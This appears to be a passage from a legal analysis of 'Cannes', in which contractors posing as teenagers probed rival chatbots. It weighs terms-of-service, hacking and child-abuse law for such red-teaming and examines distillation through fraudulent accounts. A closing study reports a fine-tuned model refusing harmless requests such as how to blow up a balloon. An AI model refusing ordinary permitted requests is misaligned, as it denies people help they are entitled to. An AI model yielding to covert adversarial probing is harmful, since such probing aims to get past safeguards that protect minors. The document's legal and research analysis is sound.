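Google's terms contain a similar list. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, first recorded the clause on 6 March 2026, while Cannes was still active. It quotes a version captured in July that bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection", except in Google's own safety and bug-testing programs. The clause also bans fake accounts, hiding one's identity in order to break the terms, and using Google's AI-generated content to develop machine learning models. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for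 attempts to bypass its safety protections. They either missed the Cannes accounts or did not connect them to Meta.

Character.AI's complaint, as quoted in the press, doesn't identify the clause that Meta allegedly broke. The Next Web summarizes the company's terms as a ban on harmful, exploitative and illegal content. That ban could cover a worker who steered a character into sexual talk while posing as a child. It would be much harder to apply to a worker who mentioned an eating disorder to see whether the character offered help.

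OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is the broadest of these clauses because it depends on why someone sends a message. A worker who typed a question that a worried 15-year-old might ask would not be bypassing the safeguards, which exist to handle such questions, but would still break OpenAI's policy if the purpose was to test the answer. Google's ban on adversarial prompting probably covers only the prompts that tried to get around a refusal.

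It is less clear whether Meta broke the rules on competing models. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the replies they receive, so copying them into a spreadsheet did not in itself take OpenAI's property. The terms forbid automatic extraction, but Cannes workers copied the replies by hand. Whether Meta broke these rules would depend on what it did with the spreadsheets afterwards.

OpenAI made this restriction much more detailed in the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026. Developers may not use its models' outputs to score, rank or select training material for a rival model, even if someone else does the work for them or the outputs came from an evaluation. If Meta repeated Cannes now, it could compare failure rates under this rule, but it could not use ChatGPT's answers to choose training examples for Meta AI, even if it copied none of their text.

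### Whom the contract binds

A worker who clicks "accept" makes a contract with the operator, even under a false name. The law lets minors back out of most contracts, but that right doesn't extend to an adult posing as a 15-year-old.

OpenAI's terms require anyone who opens an account for an organization to have the authority to accept the terms on its behalf. The Cannes workers opened accounts as part of their jobs, and a spreadsheet listed the profiles. OpenAI would therefore have a good argument that Covalen had authorized them and was also bound by the terms.

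Whether the contracts also bind Meta would depend on what it authorized Covalen to do. A company that authorizes an agent to make a contract for it is usually bound, even if the other side never learns the company's name. Covalen was Meta's agent in this sense if Meta told it to open the accounts on Meta's behalf. If Meta only ordered a set of replies and left the method to Covalen, it could argue that the contracts were not its own. Meta's instructions to Covalen are not public.

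A court has held a company responsible for false accounts that its contractors created. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ had hired freelancers to check information on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and some of them used invented identities. A federal judge in California ruled in November 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly because of those identities. The companies then settled, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. This agreed sum doesn't show what a court would have awarded for the false accounts alone. HiQ had also accepted LinkedIn's terms itself, so the court didn't have to decide whether the freelancers' agreement to them bound hiQ.

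Even if Meta was not a party to the contracts, OpenAI could sue it for inducing Covalen or the workers to break them. Under California law, OpenAI would have to prove that Meta knew of the contract, intended the breach and caused it by wrongful or unjustified conduct, and that the breach harmed OpenAI. Meta would find it hard to deny knowing that ChatGPT accounts come with terms, but OpenAI would find the harm harder to prove.

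Where the workers lived affects where a dispute would be heard. In Ireland, a ChatGPT user's contract is with a Dublin company, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, but claims about business use go to courts in San Francisco under California law. Outside Europe, OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration, although the company can still ask a court to stop abuse of its service. The absence of a public lawsuit therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI has made no claim against Meta.

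### What a rival could recover

The closest guide to damages is X Corp.'s lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, filed in July 2023, two years before the center tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend*. The center had used a tool to scrape, or automatically collect, 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that X, then called Twitter, had reinstated after earlier bans. It reported that these accounts could bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. X alleged that the scraping broke its terms of service, and that it had lost at least tens of millions of dollars because advertisers stopped spending after reading the center's publications.

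In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024), Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the whole suit. He held that X could not recover its advertising losses even if the center had broken X's terms of service, and he did not decide whether it had.

Under California law, a party that breaks a contract generally pays only for losses it could reasonably have foreseen when it made the contract. When the center joined Twitter in 2019, it could not have known that Elon Musk would buy the company, reinstate banned users and lose advertisers after the center wrote about those users. Breyer also relied on the First Amendment, under which a company that wants compensation for what critics publish about it normally has to prove defamation. The company can't avoid that burden by suing over how the critics gathered their information.

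X would have had a better claim to costs that the research caused directly. Breyer discussed two cases in which anti-abortion activists infiltrated meetings and secretly recorded people, in one case using false identification and a phony company. Appeals judges allowed claims for the cost of the infiltration and better security, because the victims would have needed to protect themselves even if the activists had published nothing.

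X tried at a late stage to add costs of this kind, describing up to a hundred or more hours of staff time and new defenses costing tens of thousands of dollars or more. Breyer refused to let it amend the claim, partly because the center had published how it collected the posts, so there was little to investigate. He added that a company can't spend money on preventing further breaches and automatically recover the money from whoever broke its terms.

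OpenAI would have a stronger claim for investigation costs than X did. Cannes involved hundreds of workers, hidden identities and an unknown number of accounts, and Meta had published nothing that would help OpenAI find the accounts. A company that organizes false accounts can also foresee that the operator will want to trace them.

But the sum would probably be small. If five OpenAI engineers each spent two 40-hour weeks tracing the accounts, at $100 an hour, their work would cost $40,000. At a cent each, generating 45,000 replies in the August round would have cost OpenAI another $450, and even ten times the total would hardly deter Meta.

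OpenAI also couldn't easily claim for damage to its reputation. Meta published no results, and any customers who left after WIRED's story would have been reacting to the reporting. OpenAI might argue that Meta saved money by learning from ChatGPT's safeguards, but contract damages normally compensate the victim's loss and don't take away the other side's gain.

Operators also have to show loss when the defendant acted for profit, and they have struggled to do so. X sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells online data, alleging that it had accessed X's platform by unauthorized means. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a judge rejected that part of the contract claim because X had not described any actual impairment of its servers.

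X has appealed in its case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, arguing that its claims were about data security and not speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. If the court sides with X, operators may find it easier to claim the cost of responding to covert research, and perhaps the cost of bad publicity.

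The judges could also go further in the researchers' favor. EFF, a digital rights group, and other organizations argued in a brief that California does not enforce contract terms that discourage speech on matters of public interest (EFF, 2024). Breyer had not needed to decide this point. If the judges accept this argument, it would help watchdog groups that test chatbots through false accounts and publish what they find. It would help Meta much less, because Meta kept its results private and so can't easily say that the terms stopped it from informing anyone.

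For a small organization, the suit itself can do more harm than the damages. Breyer cited a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been canceled, stalled or redirected. More than half of those interviewed mentioned a fear of being sued. Meta can afford to defend such a case, so an unclear rule deters academics more than a competitor.

An operator's most practical remedy is to close the tester's accounts. OpenAI can also ask a court to order a tester to stop. Such an order would matter more to Meta than a $40,000 bill, because violating it could lead to penalties for contempt.

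### Older clauses against publishing benchmarks

Software companies have long restricted unwelcome tests. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published benchmarks in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its approval. Other companies adopted similar terms, which became known as DeWitt clauses.

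American law limits contract terms that restrict the publication of reviews and test results. In 2003 a New York court found that Network Associates, which sold McAfee security software, had used deceptive wording in a clause requiring customers to get its consent before publishing reviews or benchmark results, and barred the company from using the clause. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or assessments of a product's performance. But it does not give anyone a right to open a false account, and it does not protect companies such as Meta.

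A DeWitt clause allows private testing but restricts publication, so Cannes would have complied with one. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, as worded, covers the testing itself, whether or not the tester publishes the results.

Amazon's cloud computing terms take a fairer approach. Customers may publish benchmarks if they provide enough information for others to repeat the test and let Amazon benchmark their own products in return. Under a similar rule for chatbots, Meta could have tested ChatGPT and published the scores, but it would have had to give OpenAI the prompts and let it run the same tests on Meta AI.

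### When breaking the rules becomes hacking

The CFAA, the main American hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Doing so to obtain information can bring up to a year in prison for a first offense, or up to five if the purpose was commercial advantage. Victims can also sue. If breaking terms of service were enough to violate the act, testing a competitor's chatbot through false accounts could be a serious crime.

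The Supreme Court mostly closed off that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to use a license plate database only for police work, but he searched it in return for money. The justices held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the information was open to him whatever his motive. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and warned that the government's reading could criminalize using a pseudonym on Facebook.

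The justices left open whether only technical barriers can put a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too. A contract that limits how people may use a service they can already enter is different from one that bars them entirely, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Lower courts have therefore continued to work out which restrictions count as limits on access.

The dummy accounts fit the Court's idea of an open gate quite well. An adult in Dublin or California could open a ChatGPT account with a true birth date and ask the same questions. Claiming to be 15 gave the worker an account with the same or fewer permissions, so the lie did not provide access to anything the operator had denied to adults.

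The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) wanted to create profiles of invented job seekers and employers to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. They feared prosecution because the sites' terms banned false information. Judge John Bates, in Washington, DC, ruled that breaking those terms would not by itself violate the CFAA. He dismissed the case because the researchers' plans were not a crime.

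The ruling came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. But Bates based it on what the CFAA means by access, not on an exception for people who study discrimination. The same reasoning would protect a company that tests a competitor, even if its motives are less admirable.

The legal position changes once an operator has told someone to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a website called Power had collected information from Facebook with users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched addresses and carried on. The federal appeals court for the western United States held that breaking Facebook's terms did not violate the CFAA, but that continuing after the letter and the block was access without authorization. Competitors of Meta, as Facebook is now called, would be likely to use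 this ruling against it.

OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know about Cannes while it was running, so they could not have sent Meta such a letter then. Automatic systems might still have suspended individual accounts for sending dangerous prompts. If a worker then registered again under another invented name, the operator could argue that the worker had returned after a ban. It isn't publicly known whether this happened, and it is unclear whether suspending an imaginary teenager's account also withdraws permission from the adult behind it.

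A company that sues under the CFAA usually also has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Breyer held that this loss must involve harm to computers or data, and rejected X's claim for the cost of internal investigations and lawyers' fees. X's case was harder to make because the Center for Countering Digital Hate had accessed data on another company's servers. OpenAI runs ChatGPT's accounts itself, so it could point to the cost of finding and disabling the workers' accounts. That might meet the $5,000 threshold, but OpenAI would still have to prove that the workers lacked authorization.

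California's computer crime law is broader than the CFAA in one respect. It punishes people who knowingly access a computer and take or use data "without permission", and federal appeals judges have held that the access itself need not be unauthorized. OpenAI could argue that it never permitted a competitor to collect replies through false accounts. Meta could answer that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the replies. A claim under this law is more plausible than one under the CFAA, but still doubtful.

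### The Justice Department's policy on fictional accounts

The Justice Department's 2022 policy makes a federal prosecution even less likely. It protects good-faith security research and lists conduct that does not by itself justify charges under the CFAA. The list includes "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites", the kind of accounts researchers use to detect discrimination. It also includes using pseudonyms on a social network that forbids them and violating an access restriction that appears only in terms of service.

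Chatbots aren't on the list, but the reasoning applies to them. A prosecutor would need something more than a false birth date, such as access to another user's conversations. Meta could therefore benefit from this part of the policy without proving that Cannes was good-faith research.

The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind judges, state prosecutors or competitors who sue. The department can change it without Congress's approval. It covers only access to computers, so it does not protect a company if the content of a test message or a reply breaks another criminal law.

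### Irish and British law

Irish law matters because Covalen operates in Dublin, although it isn't publicly known whether all the Cannes workers were there. The main hacking offense, in the Criminal Justice (Offences Relating to Information Systems) Act 2017, applies to someone who intentionally accesses an information system "by infringing a security measure", without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. Registering an account through the normal sign-up page and logging in with its password does not seem to infringe a security measure, as guessing another user's password does.

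The European Union directive behind the Irish law supports this reading. Its introduction states that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability when that breach is the only reason the access was unauthorized. An Irish court would probably use this passage to interpret the act, though the passage would not have the same force as the act's own wording.

An older Irish offense is harder to dismiss. The Criminal Justice (Theft and Fraud Offences) Act 2001 makes it a crime to operate a computer dishonestly in order to make a gain or cause a loss, even if no one breaches a security measure. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. A prosecutor could argue that false accounts are dishonest and that Covalen used them to earn money from Meta.

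There are two good answers to that argument. Under the act, conduct is dishonest only if the person has no claim of right made in good faith, and a worker who believed the employer was running a legitimate safety test could rely on this. The gain must also be money or other property, so a better understanding of ChatGPT's safeguards might not count. A prosecution of the workers seems very unlikely, and one of the companies would need much better evidence about Cannes's purpose than the public has.

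British law has a broader hacking offense. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it can be a crime to use a computer to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that anyone defeated a security measure. Parliament wrote the act without a defense for researchers, and British security firms have long campaigned for one.

A user who got an account by giving false details could argue that the operator still consented to the access, since it opened the account and answered the questions. An operator would reply that it never consented to access by a competitor's undercover tester. It is uncertain which argument would win. The act would apply only if a worker, a computer or some other significant part of the conduct was in Britain, and there is no public evidence that any part of Cannes took place there.

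Unlike Breyer's approach, British and Irish contract law helps operators by letting a court find a breach and award a token sum even when the claimant proves no loss. OpenAI could therefore win such a ruling, but its own terms would normally send a dispute about business use in Ireland to San Francisco.

### Why researchers asked for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the copyright rule that worried AI researchers, bans bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Those works include software, so a researcher who bypasses an AI model's protections might break the law even without copying anything. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already had one, but it covered security flaws and did not clearly extend to bias or harmful answers.

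In the round that began in 2023, supporters asked for an exemption for research into such problems in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting this work, but the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice in October 2024.

The office rejected the request because it concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, including their power to suspend accounts, rather than from the copyright law. An exemption from the ban would not have stopped companies from closing those accounts under their terms of service.

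This reasoning suggests that Cannes was also unlikely to violate the ban. Typing a prompt into a chatbot does not unlock its program, even if the prompt persuades the model to give an answer it should have refused. A tester who broke encryption to read the model's code would be much more likely to violate the ban. The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027, so researchers can ask again in the round before then. It is unclear whether anyone has.

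### How the rules apply to Cannes

The assessments below assume that the published facts are correct and do not consider how Meta may have later used the replies. Claims about trade secrets or unfair competition would depend on that use.

| Rule | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google's rules on false details and fake accounts | Likely breach | Workers registered invented people |
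| OpenAI's bans on unsolicited testing and bypassing safeguards | Likely breach in the later months | Both bans appeared in the policy by October 2025 |
| Google's ban on adversarial prompting | Likely breach for some prompts | Many prompts sought answers that the safeguards should block |
| Character.AI's terms | Doubtful | The company alleges a breach, but has not publicly identified the clause |
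| Bans on developing competing models | Doubtful | Meta denies training on the results, and other uses are unknown |
| CFAA | Unlikely breach | Breaking terms is not enough, and nobody had told Meta to stop |
| California's computer crime law | Doubtful | OpenAI's terms give users the replies |
| Ireland's 2017 hacking law | Unlikely breach | Workers used ordinary accounts and their own passwords |
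| Ireland's 2001 law on dishonest computer use | Doubtful | Dishonesty and financial gain would be hard to prove |
| Britain's Computer Misuse Act | Doubtful | The offense is broad, but no link to Britain is known |
| US ban on getting around copyright protections | Unlikely breach | Prompting a chatbot does not unlock its program |

It is also unclear whether Meta, Covalen or the individual workers are responsible for the contract breaches. The workers are the easiest to connect to the accounts because they accepted the terms, but suing them would bring the operators little money and much bad publicity. Covalen could be liable if it authorized the accounts, and Meta if it directed their creation or knowingly induced the breaches.

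Repeating the project could be much riskier. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI now know about it, and any of them could write to Meta withdrawing permission for the company and its contractors to use their services. If Covalen's workers then opened new accounts under false names, Meta could no longer argue that it had merely broken the terms of a service open to everyone. The same test might then count as hacking under the ruling Meta won against Power Ventures.

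## Criminal law on sexual prompts written as a child

Some Covalen workers feared creating or saving child sexual abuse material, which would be a crime, and far more serious than a breach of contract. Under American law, a text-only reply from the chatbot was unlikely to involve such a crime, but an image would have carried a real legal risk. In Ireland, where Covalen operates, even some written replies could be illegal to keep.

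### What the lawyers concluded

WIRED showed examples of the Cannes material to two lawyers who specialize in online speech. According to The Next Web, the lawyers said it did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or illegal obscenity. The prompts WIRED described support this view. The supposed 13-year-old who was pregnant by an adult neighbor described a crime but asked for medical help, not sexual content.

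The lawyers could judge only what they saw. If prompts about sex or romance made up the same share of the August round as of WIRED's spreadsheet, the round contained nearly 2,900 of them. Even someone who read all 239 in the spreadsheet would then have seen only about one in twelve. Many may have been innocent questions about relationships, and the number that asked for sexual content isn't publicly known.

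A chatbot can also give an unlawful reply to a lawful prompt, which is what the workers feared. It is unclear whether the lawyers read any of the replies or considered any non-American law.

### American law on text and images

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the federal law on child sexual abuse material covers images and not text. The federal ban on soliciting this material also concerns images.

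AI-generated images are a harder case. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. Congress responded with a new law in 2003. According to Mai and colleagues, federal law now covers an AI-generated image if it depicts an identifiable real child, is indistinguishable from a real child, or is obscene. A tester therefore can't assume that a realistic image is legal just because the child in it is invented.

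Obscenity law can also reach text. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions. An average person applying community standards must find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, it must be patently offensive, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court held the same year that a book without pictures can be obscene. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of Thomas Arthur, a Texan whose website published written stories about the sexual abuse of children.

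In theory, a chatbot's sexual reply to a supposed child could be obscene too. But the Cannes workers copied replies into a company's spreadsheets, whereas Arthur ran a public website. A prosecutor would also find it hard to show that an answer about pregnancy or contraception appealed to a prurient interest. There is no public sign that anyone prosecuted the Wall Street Journal's reporters over the sexual role-play in their tests of Meta's chatbots.

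There is no public evidence that any chatbot sent a Cannes worker a sexual image. An ordinary medical illustration, like the one workers sent, has scientific value and is very unlikely to be obscene.

The main federal offenses apply to people who act knowingly. A worker who asked for help and unexpectedly received an illegal image would therefore have a good defense against a charge of creating it. The legal risk would increase if the worker realized what the image was and saved it anyway.

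### What to do with an illegal reply

Federal law gives a defense to someone who possesses fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. The defense fails if the person keeps the images or lets anyone other than law enforcement see them. Pasting one into a shared spreadsheet or sending it to a supervisor for advice could forfeit the defense. A project like Cannes would therefore need a separate procedure for illegal images, and Meta has not published one.

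Online platforms must also report child sexual abuse material, when they become aware of it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that collects these reports nationwide. Since 2024 they have had to preserve the reported material for a year, according to Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). It is unclear whether Meta or Covalen would have had to report an illegal image that appeared in ChatGPT, since Congress wrote the duty for companies that provide online services, and ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI.

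The Tech Coalition, an industry group, advises companies that test their own models to set up reporting procedures before they start (*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, 2026). It has also created a template for telling NCMEC that an image came from a test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim.

A company whose product a rival tests in secret can't use the template this way, because it doesn't know about the test. If OpenAI had reported a sexual conversation from a dummy account, the authorities might have spent time looking for a child who didn't exist. No one has reported this happening during Cannes, but the reporting system had little spare capacity. It already received over 30 million reports a year, and Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, warned that platforms would overload it by reporting all AI-generated abuse images, including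 those the First Amendment protects (Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*).

### Irish and British law on written replies

Irish law gave the workers more reason to worry about text. The Child Trafficking and Pornography Act 1998 includes documents in its definition of a visual representation, so it can cover a written description of a child in explicit sexual activity, even if the child is invented. A sexual story with a 13-year-old character might fall under the act, but advice to a pregnant 13-year-old would not.

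As passed, the act also gives a defense to people who can prove they possessed the material for "bona fide research". Covalen could argue that safety benchmarking is research, but a court might be less willing to accept this if the main purpose were commercial. It is unclear whether any Irish court has considered the defense in a case about AI testing.

In Britain, both realistic AI-generated abuse images and cruder ones, such as cartoons, are illegal. Possessing written advice on how to abuse children sexually is also an offense, unless the person has a legitimate reason or another defense. If a chatbot gave such advice, a tester who saved the reply might have to justify keeping it. British law matters here because Parliament has approved a way to protect testers, although there is no known link between Cannes and Britain.

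### Britain's plan for authorized testers

In November 2025 the British government announced that it would let "authorised testers" check whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse images. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that these testers would include technology companies and child safety charities. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that companies were "legally blocked" from this testing or faced significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

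Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government had already planned a power to permit tests of image generators. It widened this power to cover other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming techniques, according to the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The change matters for chatbots because they can give such advice without producing an image.

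The resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lets the Secretary of State create a defense for people whom the Secretary has authorized to test technology. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the Secretary has to make regulations before anyone can use the defense. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in November that the scheme was not yet operational.

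The act does not limit authorization to particular kinds of organization. The memorandum describes candidates only as organizations with "a legitimate need" to test and adds that the minister may also authorize government staff. The regulations may:

- set conditions for testing, or let the minister set them for each tester
- let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorization
- charge testers fees to cover the cost of running the scheme
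- make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions.

Hanson promised strict safeguards and oversight, but the government has not yet settled the details, such as how testers must store or destroy illegal replies. Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorization.

The act does not require testers to own the technology they test, so a minister could authorize Meta to test ChatGPT, or a charity to test both ChatGPT and Meta AI. But the defense would apply only to listed offenses, including those on indecent images of children, obscene publications, indecent messages and written advice on abusing children. It would not cover offenses under the Computer Misuse Act or override OpenAI's terms of service, so a company testing a rival's chatbot would still need the rival's permission to avoid those risks.

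### How American law discourages testing

Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, Mithani reports. Federal law has no comparable protection for testers, and a state exemption doesn't prevent federal prosecution.

In the United States, police can legally generate abuse images to test a model, but AI developers and reporting centers such as NCMEC cannot, according to *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). Police may lack the money or technical skill to run these tests. Developers therefore use lawful substitutes or avoid the tests.

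Kale and colleagues used ordinary pictures as a substitute for abuse images. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blond people wearing glasses. The models could still produce that combination. This suggests that removing abuse images from a model's training data may not be enough, because the model might create new ones by combining things it learned separately. But the experiment can't show whether a particular company's safeguards would prevent this.

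Critics of these restrictions say that offenders can try anything to get illegal images out of a model, while the people trying to stop them can't run the same tests. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs". An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse, said the group would do more of this work if it knew which parts were legally risky.

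Companies do fear prosecution, but that fear doesn't explain every missing test. Over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026, users got xAI's chatbot Grok to produce an estimated three million sexualized images, about 23,000 of which showed children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*). In a January 2026 New York Times essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argued that current law deters companies from the testing that could prevent such failures.

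But more than 99 percent of the estimated total were not images of children. Federal law bans sharing sexual images of adults without their consent, but not creating them, so xAI could have tested for those images at much less legal risk, for example with adult volunteers. Fixing that problem might have prevented some of the child images too. The legal risk is also much lower for text, so an American company can't use it as a general excuse for not testing how its chatbot answers sexual messages from teenagers.

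### Proposals to protect American testers

Pfefferkorn prefers a narrow federal safe harbor for companies that test their models for child sexual abuse material. Alternatively, the Justice Department could publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it.

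Congress has considered related bills that would not fill this gap. One from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim concerns screening AI training data, according to Cornyn's office. The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect cloud companies that store abuse material for law enforcement. It passed the Senate and went to the House in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). In June, senators moved to add several child safety bills to the annual defense bill, but these would create new liability for companies and offenders, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026). It is unclear whether any member of Congress has introduced a bill to protect testers.

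One objection to a safe harbor is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. That would protect Covalen's workers when they tested Meta AI for Meta, but presumably not when they tested ChatGPT without OpenAI's agreement. It would also exclude a university or watchdog group that had no contract with OpenAI, so the company would again decide who could test its product for the most serious failures.

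## How to tell safety research from competitive intelligence

Whether a company had permission for a test doesn't settle whether it misused the replies or used them only to protect children. Meta could have used the Cannes spreadsheets in at least four ways: to find dangers, set its own rules, advertise or train a model. The replies would look the same in each case, so outsiders need other evidence to judge the tester's purpose.

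### Four uses for the same replies

A tester who finds a dangerous reply takes nothing from the rival. Suppose Meta had found that ChatGPT gave harmful dieting advice to a tester posing as a 13-year-old. If Meta had told OpenAI, OpenAI would have received free testing, whereas only Meta AI's users could have benefited if Meta had kept the reply private.

A company can also use a rival's replies to write its own rules. Suppose ChatGPT gives a suicidal teenager a crisis line and keeps talking, while Meta AI gives the number and ends the conversation. Meta's policy staff could read both replies and decide that ChatGPT's approach was better. OpenAI may have paid clinicians to develop that approach, while Meta would pay only for a contractor's time. But any teenager with an account can see how ChatGPT responds, and companies in most industries learn from their competitors' visible choices, so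 it would be odd to forbid this for child safety.

Advertising can take customers from the rival. A company might claim that its chatbot fails half as often as ChatGPT, based on a test in which it chose the prompts and graded the answers itself. American law lets a competitor sue over false or misleading advertising about its product, so the company might have to defend its method in court. Nobody has reported that Meta used Cannes results in an advertisement.

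Training a model on a rival's replies takes more from the rival than any other use of them, because it can turn the rival's work directly into a competing product. Meta denies using the replies this way.

### How replies become training data

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Companies often distill their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of copying Claude, calls distillation a legitimate method. The dispute is about using someone else's model as the teacher without permission.

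The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, needs only a prompt and a reply, and the Cannes workers had both. Engineers discard the unusable replies and have the student predict the rest one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For a prompt x and a saved reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the quantity

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the saved reply. A token to which the student gave a 10 percent chance adds 2.3 to the sum, while one at 90 percent adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the student to bring the loss down, so it becomes more likely to answer similar prompts in the teacher's manner.

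Engineers can also train on preferences, for example by pairing ChatGPT's reply with a worse one from Meta AI and adjusting Meta's model to favor the better answer. They can also use the teacher as a grader. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria, which gave DeepSeek a signal for training its own model. The Cannes spreadsheets held replies to supposed children, so they would have been little use for this.

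People can also pass on a rival's answers, as Google's contractors reportedly did when they rewrote Bard's replies to match or beat ChatGPT's. Covalen employed annotators who wrote example answers for Meta's models. If one of them had read ChatGPT's reply to a teenager in crisis and then written a similar one, Meta could have trained on the new text without copying a sentence. Nobody has reported that this happened. Meta says it does not train on competitor benchmarking, but it is unclear whether that would rule out this kind of training.

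### How 45,000 replies compare with other collections

Researchers have taught models to refuse harmful requests with far fewer examples than Cannes produced. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used 200 safety examples in a training set of 2,000. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used 256 alongside 1,024 ordinary examples. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) used 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals. These came from BeaverTails, a public collection of 330,000 prompts and replies that people labeled under 14 categories of harm.

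In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. If each prompt in the August round of Cannes produced one reply, that round generated about 0.3 percent as many exchanges.

Later allegations involved larger numbers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) counted more than 151 million from May to July. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would match the total for the August round of Cannes in about 22 minutes.

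| Collection | Size | Size relative to the August round of Cannes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in *Think Before Refusal* | 200 | 1/225 |
| Safety examples used by Kim and Kim | 256 | 1/176 |
| Refusals in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* | 5,000 | 1/9 |
| Cannes, August 2025 | More than 45,000 prompts | 1 |
| DeepSeek's alleged campaign | More than 150,000 exchanges | 3 times |
| BeaverTails | 330,000 pairs | 7 times |
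| Moonshot AI's alleged campaign | More than 3.4 million exchanges | 76 times |
| MiniMax's alleged campaign | More than 13 million exchanges | 289 times |
| Alibaba's alleged campaign, May to July 2026 | More than 151 million exchanges | About 3,400 times |

The figures for the campaigns come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. It attributed the first three campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including Alibaba and the three that Anthropic accused in February.

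### What the replies could teach a model

The August round was large enough to teach a model to refuse. Kim and Kim trained four small models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on their 256 safety examples and varied how the refusals were written. When the refusals opened with a stock apology followed by an explanation, the trained Llama model complied with only 2 percent of the requests on each of two lists of harmful prompts. But it also properly answered only about 40 percent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

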